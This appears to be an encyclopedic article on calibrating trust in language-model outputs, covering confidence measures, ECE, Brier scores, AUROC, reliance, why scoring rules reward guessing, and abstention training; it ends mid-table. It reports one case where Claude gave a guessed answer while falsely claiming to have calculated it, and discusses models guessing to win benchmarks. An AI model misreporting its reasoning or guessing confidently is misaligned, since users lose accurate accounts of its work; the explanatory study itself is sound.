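# Calibrating trust in language-model outputs: signals of confidence, guessing and hidden assumptions

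## What calibration, confidence and reliance mean

Calibrating trust in a language model means relying on its answers as much as their accuracy justifies, and no more. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around one. People now ask these systems about law, medicine, business and daily life. The answers are fluent and many are right, but it is hard to tell which. Computer scientists work on this problem by measuring how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, while psychologists and interface designers study when people act on a machine's advice.

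Albert Einstein's date of birth, 14 March 1879, recurs throughout the text that language models learn from, and models seldom get it wrong, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that when researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the date of birth of Adam Kalai, the first author of that article, they got three different dates, all wrong. They also got three different wrong titles for his doctoral dissertation. A user who asks for Kalai's date of birth only once sees a single date, stated as briefly and confidently as Einstein's, with nothing on the screen to show that it is a guess.

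### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, put the average English token at about three quarters of a word. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token, appends it and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls the draw: near zero the likeliest token nearly always wins, and at higher settings unlikely tokens come up more often. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

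p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of 0.73, so a long answer has a low probability merely because it is long. Researchers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is 0.9.

In the birthday case, almost all the probability for Einstein's month of birth would fall on March. For a person whom the training text hardly mentions, it might be spread about evenly over all twelve months. In both cases the model draws a month, then a day to follow it, and produces a complete, grammatical sentence. The wide spread computed for the lesser-known person could have warned the user, but the chat window does not display it.

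Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining adjusts it to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents. Further training, much of it on human ratings of answers, then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. The model produces accurate and invented passages by the same process and with the same fluency, as Sharpton and colleagues stress. Both training stages also push models towards guessing. Most current assistants can also search the web, which removes some errors but introduces others, since a model can misread a page it finds.

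### Four things called confidence

A model's "confidence" can mean different things. One is the probability that the model computes for a string of words. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that this is the only signal of confidence that exists by construction; every other kind needs a prompt or an interpreter. But the probability is for one particular wording. "14 March 1879" and "March 14, 1879" state the same fact and split its probability, so neither figure alone is the probability that the fact is true.

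A user can also ask a model to rate its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The model generates this number token by token, like the rest of its output, and nothing guarantees that it agrees with the computed probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is poorly calibrated, and the other way round.

Hedges, flat assertions and refusals can also convey how confident a model is. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. DeepSeek's reply began "Of course!" and gave an invented expansion, "Perfect Guard Group Buy". In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classify such wording as communication, separate from calibration, because a hedge or an assurance does not establish whether the claim is correct.

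The last kind of confidence is the confidence a reader attributes to the model, based on all the visible cues at once. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that readers tend to mistake stylistic polish for reliability. Experiments have measured how far readers' estimates differ from the model's own.

Calibration concerns how well any of these matches the truth, but they can also be compared with one another. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call a model's language faithful when its hedging follows its internal uncertainty, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Faithful language can still mislead. If a model gives the same wrong date in all twenty tries and calls it certain, it misinforms the user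 even though it describes its own state accurately.

### Calibration and how to score it

A source of confidence is calibrated if 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where it rains on about three in ten of the days for which a good forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers and can't be judged from one, because a wrong answer given 80% confidence may be one of the two in ten expected to be wrong.

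To measure calibration, an evaluator needs a confidence figure for each answer and a verdict of right or wrong. Answers to multiple-choice tests, arithmetic problems and short factual questions are easy to mark this way. A ten-page memorandum is harder because it may contain dozens of claims, some true, some false and some debatable, so most of the precise results about calibration come from short questions.

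Take a model that has answered 100 questions and attached one of two confidence levels to each answer.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| All answers | 100 | 68 | 32 | 68% |

Its accuracy is 68%. At both levels it overstates its chances by ten percentage points. The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups ("bins") of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence c and share right a in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers, n out of N:

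ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − c| = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.10

ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so it does not show whether confidence is too high or too low. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. Here that is 78% minus 68%, or ten percentage points.

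ECE has two weaknesses. The first is that it depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. If the 60% group had been right 75% of the time, its underconfidence would exactly offset the other group's overconfidence, so a single bin holding all 100 answers would show an error of zero, while two bins would show 0.12. The second and more serious weakness is that a model can score perfectly without indicating which answers to doubt. If it attaches 68% confidence to every answer and is right 68% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence scores don't help a user identify the 32 wrong answers.

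The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does better here. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. In the example, each of the 48 right answers at 90% adds 0.01 to the total and each of the 12 wrong ones adds 0.81; at 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36. The total is 20.6 over 100 answers, so the score is 0.206. The model that gives every answer 68% confidence scores 0.218, which is worse even though it is perfectly calibrated. The two-level model's overconfidence raises its score by 0.010, but sorting its answers into a better group and a worse one lowers it by about 0.022.

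The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty. If an answer has a probability q of being right, the expected penalty for announcing p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. In the group of 60, where the true rate is 80%, the average penalty per answer is 0.17 for announcing 90% and 0.16 for announcing 80%.

However, Brier scores from different tests do not compare well, and a score means little unless it is compared with other models' scores on the same questions. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses as a baseline a model that guesses blindly among four options and gives each guess 25% confidence. It scores 0.1875, which is better (lower) than the 0.206 of a model that is right more than two thirds of the time. The guesser does better because its failures are so predictable.

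### Discrimination and the price of leaving questions unanswered

The constant 68% lacks discrimination, the power of a confidence signal to separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right answer and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

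The example has 68 right answers and 32 wrong ones, which gives 2,176 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence (90% against 60%) in 960 pairs, the two are tied in 976, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 240. Counting each tie as half gives (960 + 488) / 2,176, or about 0.67. The constant model scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

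AUROC uses only the order of the confidence figures, so stretching or shrinking the scale does not change it. A model that gave 60% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1 but poor calibration, because none of the answers marked 50% would be right. Anyone who knew the pattern could still separate the right answers from the wrong ones without error.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination should come first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense find AUROC less useful in deployment because it doesn't measure whether answers given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Yona and colleagues prioritise discrimination. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because the confidence models report about themselves is often on the wrong scale. Calibration is easier to correct than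 discrimination. With a record of past answers, an operator can relabel the 90% group as 80% and the 60% group as 50%. Calibration error falls to zero and the Brier score improves from 0.206 to 0.196, but AUROC stays at 0.67 because each answer remains in the same group. A user who sees "90%" without such a record can only take it at face value, so calibration matters more for that user.

Discrimination also determines how many right answers must be given up to avoid wrong ones. A model, or the person using it, can withhold answers below some level of confidence. Coverage is the share of questions that still get an answer, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. At full coverage, the example model has an error rate of 32%. If it answers only at 90% confidence, coverage drops to 60% and the error rate to 20%, but it loses 20 of its 68 right answers along with 20 wrong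 ones. A stricter threshold cannot lower the error rate further without withholding every answer, because the model's confidence signal does not distinguish among the 60 that remain.

Yona and colleagues simulated this trade-off for a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on realistic factual questions, the loss was still about 28%. It fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. The simulation covers short factual questions, with answers that are either right or wrong, put to a model without search tools. The percentages will therefore not carry over to other work, though the mechanism will. A well-calibrated model can still have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors, and a developer unwilling to accept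 that loss ships a model that answers nearly everything.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The measures so far describe the model. The terms for how people respond to its answers are older than language models. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on people who work with autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines. It defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or pasting a model's answer into a report.

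Lee and See placed trust and reliance on a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because reliance also depends on factors such as workload, the effort of using the machine and people's confidence in their own skill. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust do not show whether people relied on the right advice. A survey in which most users say they distrust chatbots is therefore weak evidence about how many of them check the answers.

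Trust can fail in the same ways as a confidence signal. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, and they use "resolution" for how finely it tracks differences in capability. A user who gives every answer from the example model a 68% chance of being right has calibrated trust with no resolution. Lee and See also call trust specific when it varies with the particular function and moment. Specificity matters especially for a chatbot, which may be excellent at summarising a contract and poor at recalling a case number in the same conversation.

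### The four outcomes of reliance

An answer is right or wrong, and a user accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Answer is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

On this definition, reliance is appropriate when the user accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. People relied too much or too little on machines before chatbots existed. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost their benefits. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is one cause of overreliance, but haste can also cause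 it in people without that bias.

A user who accepts all 100 answers in the example overrelies on 32 and underrelies on none. A user who accepts only the answers marked 90% overrelies on 12 and underrelies on 20. Each relies appropriately in 68 cases. Which approach is better depends on whether acting on a false answer does more harm than rejecting a true one, and that can't be determined by measuring the model.

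How often people follow a system's advice is a poor measure of how well they judge when to follow it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right 66.7% of the time and users who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their combined accuracy is 100% if the users override only wrong answers, but 33.3% if they override only right ones.

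The four-way table doesn't show whether a user who accepts a right answer judged it well or already held the same opinion. To tell these apart, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer first, then see the machine's advice, then decide again. Some researchers count only people who began wrong and switched to correct advice, and people who began right and rejected incorrect advice. This changes the results when, for example, the person and the machine both start out wrong and the final answer is wrong. The older four-way table counts that case as overreliance, while the newer method leaves it out.

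*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises a deeper objection, that grading by outcome punishes good decisions. If someone who is right 60% of the time defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, and the system happens to be wrong, that counts as overreliance in the table. The paper proposes grading the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when users can expect the system to do better than they would alone. Grading by outcome is still useful in experiments, where the correct answers are known, but users deciding whether to act don't know the answers and can fairly be judged only on the information they had.

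Under the strategy standard, calibration and discrimination affect how many questions that user gets right. Suppose someone would get 65% of the 100 questions right unaided, equally in both groups. It makes sense to accept the 60 answers marked 90%, which are right 80% of the time, and work out the other 40 alone. That gives 48 plus 26, or 74 right answers, more than the model or the person would get alone. With the model that attaches 68% to every answer, the best this person can do is accept every answer and get 68 right. Calibration matters when the person and the model are close in accuracy. A person who is right 55% of the time and trusts the "60%" label will accept the model's answers to those 40 questions and get 20 right, instead of the 22 they would get alone.

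## What guessing is and why training encourages it

A language model guesses when it gives a specific answer with little basis for preferring it to the alternatives. The prompt that produced the three wrong birthdays asked for Kalai's date of birth only if the model knew it. OpenAI reports that the model still answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on successive tries, although he was born in the autumn. A date picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and it would still be a guess if it were. Guessing is a matter of degree, since a model that has narrowed a question down to two candidates has much better odds than one that picks from a whole year.

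### Wrong answers that are not guesses

Some wrong answers are learned misconceptions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, note that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing, and cite TruthfulQA, a test on which models repeat common human misconceptions. When a popular belief is false, the training text favours the false answer, so the model puts most of its probability on that answer and gives it nearly every time. Asking the question repeatedly and looking for disagreement will catch many guesses but miss these errors.

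In a reasoning slip, the model has the information it needs but works out the answer incorrectly. For instance, models have miscounted the letters in short words because they process text as tokens rather than letters.

To deceive, a model would have to state something that conflicts with its own internal representation of the facts, and do so in order to mislead. A guess involves no such conflict, because the model has no better answer to hide. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a borderline case. Researchers asked the chatbot Claude for the cosine of a large number that it could not easily compute. Claude sometimes gave an answer and claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no evidence of a calculation inside the model. The answer was a guess, but Claude's account of how it got there was false. The researchers compared this behavior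 to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, which is giving an answer without caring whether it is true.

A user usually can't tell from one wrong answer whether it came from a slip, a misconception or missing information, but the remedies differ. A calculator prevents many slips, and a reliable source can correct a misconception. If a model has no information about a person's birthday and no way to look it up, its best answer is "I don't know."

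### How predicting text leads to guessing

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes a model towards guessing even if the training text contains no errors and includes many "I don't know"s. They make this argument by turning the task of writing text into the task of judging it.

They start by dividing all the texts a model might plausibly produce into valid ones and errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. They then imagine a test with one question, "Is this valid?" Half the items come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors drawn at random, each equally likely. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. It marks a text as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The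 first theorem links the model's score on the test to the errors it makes when it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures calibration. When both corrections are small, the model produces errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges items on the test.

The factor of two comes from how the test is composed. Each possible error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model generates any error it wrongly accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. The model can also wrongly reject valid texts, which make up half as much of the test as they do of the training source. A model that matches its training source puts about as much probability below the cut-off as the source does. Valid texts below the cut-off can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest falls on errors.

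If a model must name the birthday of a person whose birthday never appeared in its training data, one date is valid and 364 are errors. With no information, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so it marks every date as invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

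A small δ is a weaker condition than calibration as defined earlier. δ compares the total probability the model assigns to texts above a single probability cut-off with how often those texts occur in the training source. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if there were a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, so training would make that change.

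A large δ weakens the bound. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and its δ is large wherever the training source gives answers. A model that puts all its probability on a single wrong date also has a large δ. In the birthday example, the bound for that model falls to zero, although the model is wrong every time. The theorem therefore explains guesses much better than it explains misconceptions.

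### Facts that appear only once

How high the misclassification rate gets depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from other words, but nothing about other people's birthdays helps with Kalai's. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others. They define the singleton rate as the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

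error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays). Their illustration leaves out the corrections: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The corrections matter for small datasets. With δ at zero, the bound is about 19% for a billion training examples and 8% for a million. For ten thousand it is negative and so gives no information.

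The singleton rate matters here because it estimates how much the data missed. The result does not imply that models get facts wrong when they have seen them only once. Alan Turing worked out that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of further birthday questions will concern people the sample left out. The proof by Kalai and colleagues includes a learner that recalls every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses only about the rest. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so a calibrated learner can come close to the bound for facts of this kind. Calibration alone does not ensure this, because a model that knows nothing and gives every possible text the same probability also has a δ of zero, yet gets nearly every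 birthday wrong.

Models rarely get national capitals wrong because each one appears many times in the training data. An ordinary person's date of birth may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues say that later experiments largely corroborate the link between singletons (facts that appear only once in the training data), calibration and hallucination.

The theorems make simplifying assumptions: error-free training data, a clean division between valid texts and errors, a single wording for each fact, and users whose questions resemble those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors, if anything, where these assumptions fail. An earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala was even more abstract and included no prompts. According to *Innovation* (2026), a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated in that version if it could produce statements absent from Wikipedia.

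The results apply to a model straight after pretraining. They don't measure how many guesses survive later training, or what share of today's errors come from rare facts. Books and articles get mentioned on web pages, CVs and reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low, yet invented references have been a prominent type of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less well than a database does. The singleton result does not cover this failure to retain facts that were in the data.

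### How grading rewards guessing

Developers use the later stages of training to remove such errors, and hallucination rates have fallen a lot since the early models. Kalai and colleagues blame much of what remains on how developers score and select models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining, even when the guess is a birthday picked at random.

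A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

p > L/(1 + L)

| Penalty L | Answering pays above | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 of a point and wrong answers earn zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

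Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests in use in 2025 and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may reward an answer with errors more than an admission of uncertainty. Its scale gives 5 or 6 out of 10 to a fair response with factual errors, but 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user, which is how a grader might see "I don't know". SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, scores a faulty repair the same as an admission that the model could not find one.

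Results from two OpenAI models show how this affects rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the instructions said there was no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate by 55.9, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

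### Stating the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question. They tested the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA and a simple safeguard against guessing. With this safeguard, the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer; otherwise, the model abstains.

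In the first round, the questions did not mention scoring. The safeguard cut errors sharply, but it also discarded some right answers, so every model's accuracy fell. In the second round, each question stated how much credit abstaining would earn. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the model alone and the figure after it is with the safeguard. The error rates are derived from the published scores.

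| Model | Right, rule unstated | Wrong, rule unstated | Right, told to always answer | Score, told of penalty equivalent to L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

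A developer who cares about accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models when the rule is unstated, but would adopt it under every penalty, including none, when the rule is stated. With no penalty for errors, the model had no reason to abstain, so under the safeguard it picked the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in the no-penalty column come from that second attempt, so they don't measure the value of abstaining.

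Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard. Under a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question omitted the penalty and 0.18 when it included it, while Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering.

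### Objections and replies

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of hallucination, a model's inability to retrieve the fact and its incentive not to abstain, but don't separate them empirically. The distinction matters because better scoring directly changes only the incentive. The GPT-5-mini result is some evidence that incentives have a strong effect, since one added instruction took the same model from leaving most questions unanswered to answering almost all of them. But that incentive was in the prompt, and none of the experiments trained a model under a new scoring rule, so the claim that reformed leaderboards would produce more reliable models is still a prediction.

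Training on human ratings can add to the pressure from leaderboards. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this as part of the problem, alongside the scoring explanation, because raters prefer responses that agree with them. A developer could reform every public test and still train on ratings that favour a pleasing answer over an honest "I don't know".

The same article describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. OpenAI responds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between a model's output and the true answer as a hallucination. A model that must always match the truth will sometimes fail, while one that may decline to answer can avoid stating falsehoods but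 is less useful. OpenAI also rejects the idea that rising accuracy will solve the problem by itself, since some questions have no available answer, however capable the model or its search tools.

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a chatbot a question. A model that abstains well under exam instructions might not judge the stakes of an ordinary question. Their scheme also has only three outcomes (right, wrong and abstained), so it gives no credit for a useful hedge such as "probably 1987, but check". Terven and colleagues note that a penalty makes it worthwhile to abstain below a threshold but does not ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right. The negative scores at high penalties are consistent with this, since the models were given the rule and still answered too often.

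### Reading a hallucination rate

Some tests already penalize errors. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026 to test factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Its net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals, so L = 1. The score ranges from −100 to 100.

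In the autumn 2026 standings, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on net score with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 68%. Gemini 4 Argon (4%), Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%) had the lowest hallucination rates.

Artificial Analysis calculates a model's "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not fully right, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A rate of 70% means that 70% of those responses were wrong answers, not that 70% of all the model's answers were false.

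Fable 5.1 can lead on accuracy because it recalls more facts than its rivals, and still answer wrongly in most of the cases where it lacks the right answer. Out of 100 questions, it got 68 right. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 46, so it got 22 wrong and gave partial answers or refusals on the other 10. It therefore answered wrongly on 22 of the 32 questions it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of about 70%. But of the 90 answers that were clearly right or wrong, 68 were right, or about 75%.

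| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of 100 questions | 68 | about 59 |
| Wrong, out of 100 questions | 22 | about 5 |
| Hallucination rate | about 70% | 11% |
| Share right among right and wrong answers | about 75% | about 93% |
| Net score (L = 1) | 46 | 54 |

Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if there is no penalty, and the two tie at a penalty of roughly half a point per error. At a penalty of 3 points, Fable 5.1 scores about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45.

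On its own, the hallucination rate can make a model look better or worse than it is. A model that refuses every question scores a perfect 0%. A model that answers 95 questions correctly, answers 4 incorrectly and declines 1 has a rate of 80% (4 of the 5 questions it didn't answer correctly), although only 4% of its responses are false.

### What happens inside a model that guesses

Anthropic researchers studied what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, answers a question or declines. They traced "features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found that the model declines by default, because features that lead it to say it lacks enough information are active unless something suppresses them. When a question concerned the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar entities became active and suppressed the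 default ones, so the model answered. When a question concerned Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the default features stayed active and the model declined.

The researchers tested this explanation by artificially activating the "known answer" features for the Batkin question. The model then fairly consistently replied that he plays chess. The same failure can occur without interference when the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. The familiarity can still switch off the default, and the model then makes up something plausible. This would explain why a moderately well-known name can be riskier than an obscure one. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) also reports internal signals that indicate whether a language model recognises an entity. However, familiarity with a name is only a rough proxy for knowing the particular fact the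 user wants. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between answering and abstaining. They gave ten open models, all small by current standards, a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. Just before a model produces its first word, it has a raw score for every possible next token. The researchers calculated a margin by taking the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracting the highest among tokens that begin a phrase such as "I don't know". A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the models went on to do in 97.6%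 of cases.

The margin helped distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin. To find out why, the researchers searched for the components of each network that change the margin. These made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. The ones that push the model towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that push it towards abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the result.

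Multiplying the output of the model's answer-promoting parts by ten almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but multiplying the output of its abstention-promoting parts by as much as 1,000 still left the model answering many unanswerable questions. A small separate program that used the activity of these parts to decide whether to answer was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model and cut refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%.

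The two accounts appear to disagree about which response comes first. Anthropic found that the model declines by default and that familiarity overrides this, while Nguyen and colleagues found that models lean towards answering early on and a later signal fails to correct them. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the studies used different models and methods, and one examined unfamiliar names while the other examined questions without an answer. In both accounts, a model can have a usable signal against answering and still answer. Neither shows how often this causes everyday errors. Nguyen and colleagues excluded wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a wrong date for Kalai's birthday.

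### Training a model to abstain

A developer can withhold a model's answers that score below some level of confidence, or train the model to say "I don't know". One training method, TruthRL, gives the model a point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining.

A fair test of how well models abstain compares their error rates when they answer the same share of questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives false answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it also answers only 4.95% of all questions correctly, against 72%. Neither difference shows which model is better at abstaining when it would be wrong,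 because the second might also get 99% right if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

Even when two systems answer the same share of questions, one can have a lower error rate either because it is better at recognising what it doesn't know or because it is better at answering. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. A filter withholds 30 of its answers, 24 of them wrong, which leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. A trained version of the model abstains on the same 30 questions but has learned to answer four more of the others correctly, so it makes 12 errors in 70 answers, or 17%. The trained model's error rate is lower because it answers more questions correctly, not because it is better at recognising what it doesn't know.

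Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern in practice when they tested three small open models on three sets of factual questions. When TruthRL models abstained, the original model would have been wrong 84.3% of the time. The figure was 59.5% for abstentions chosen by a crude external filter based on token probabilities, but 84.6% for a filter based on semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. They then trained models for accuracy alone and added an external filter. At equal answer rates, this combination had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average across all 27.

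An external filter also has an adjustable threshold, whereas training largely fixes how often a model answers. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL models with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining. By the same reasoning, these should make a model answer when its chance of being right exceeds 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of nine settings, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. One model answered 19.5% of the questions in one set when the reward for abstaining was −0.5 and 23.2% when it was +0.5, although the higher reward should have made it answer less often.

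Terven and colleagues compared both approaches on Qwen3-14B, an open model, with a small training budget. Rewarding the model for abstaining at the right times brought no consistent gain. A separately trained selector, which screened each answer before release, did better than a filter based on the model's own assessment. On trivia questions, the error rate fell from 23.0% to 14.5% even though the share of questions answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%. When the researchers applied the selector, without adjusting it, to questions from a different collection, it still beat the filter but scored worse than a system that never answers.

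## Measuring uncertainty from probabilities, repeated answers and internal activity

A filter that withholds doubtful answers needs a score for each answer. One way to get one is to ask the model how sure it is. Researchers have also developed four kinds of score that don't depend on the model's stated confidence.

| Signal | How to obtain it | Extra cost | Can a chatbot user get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
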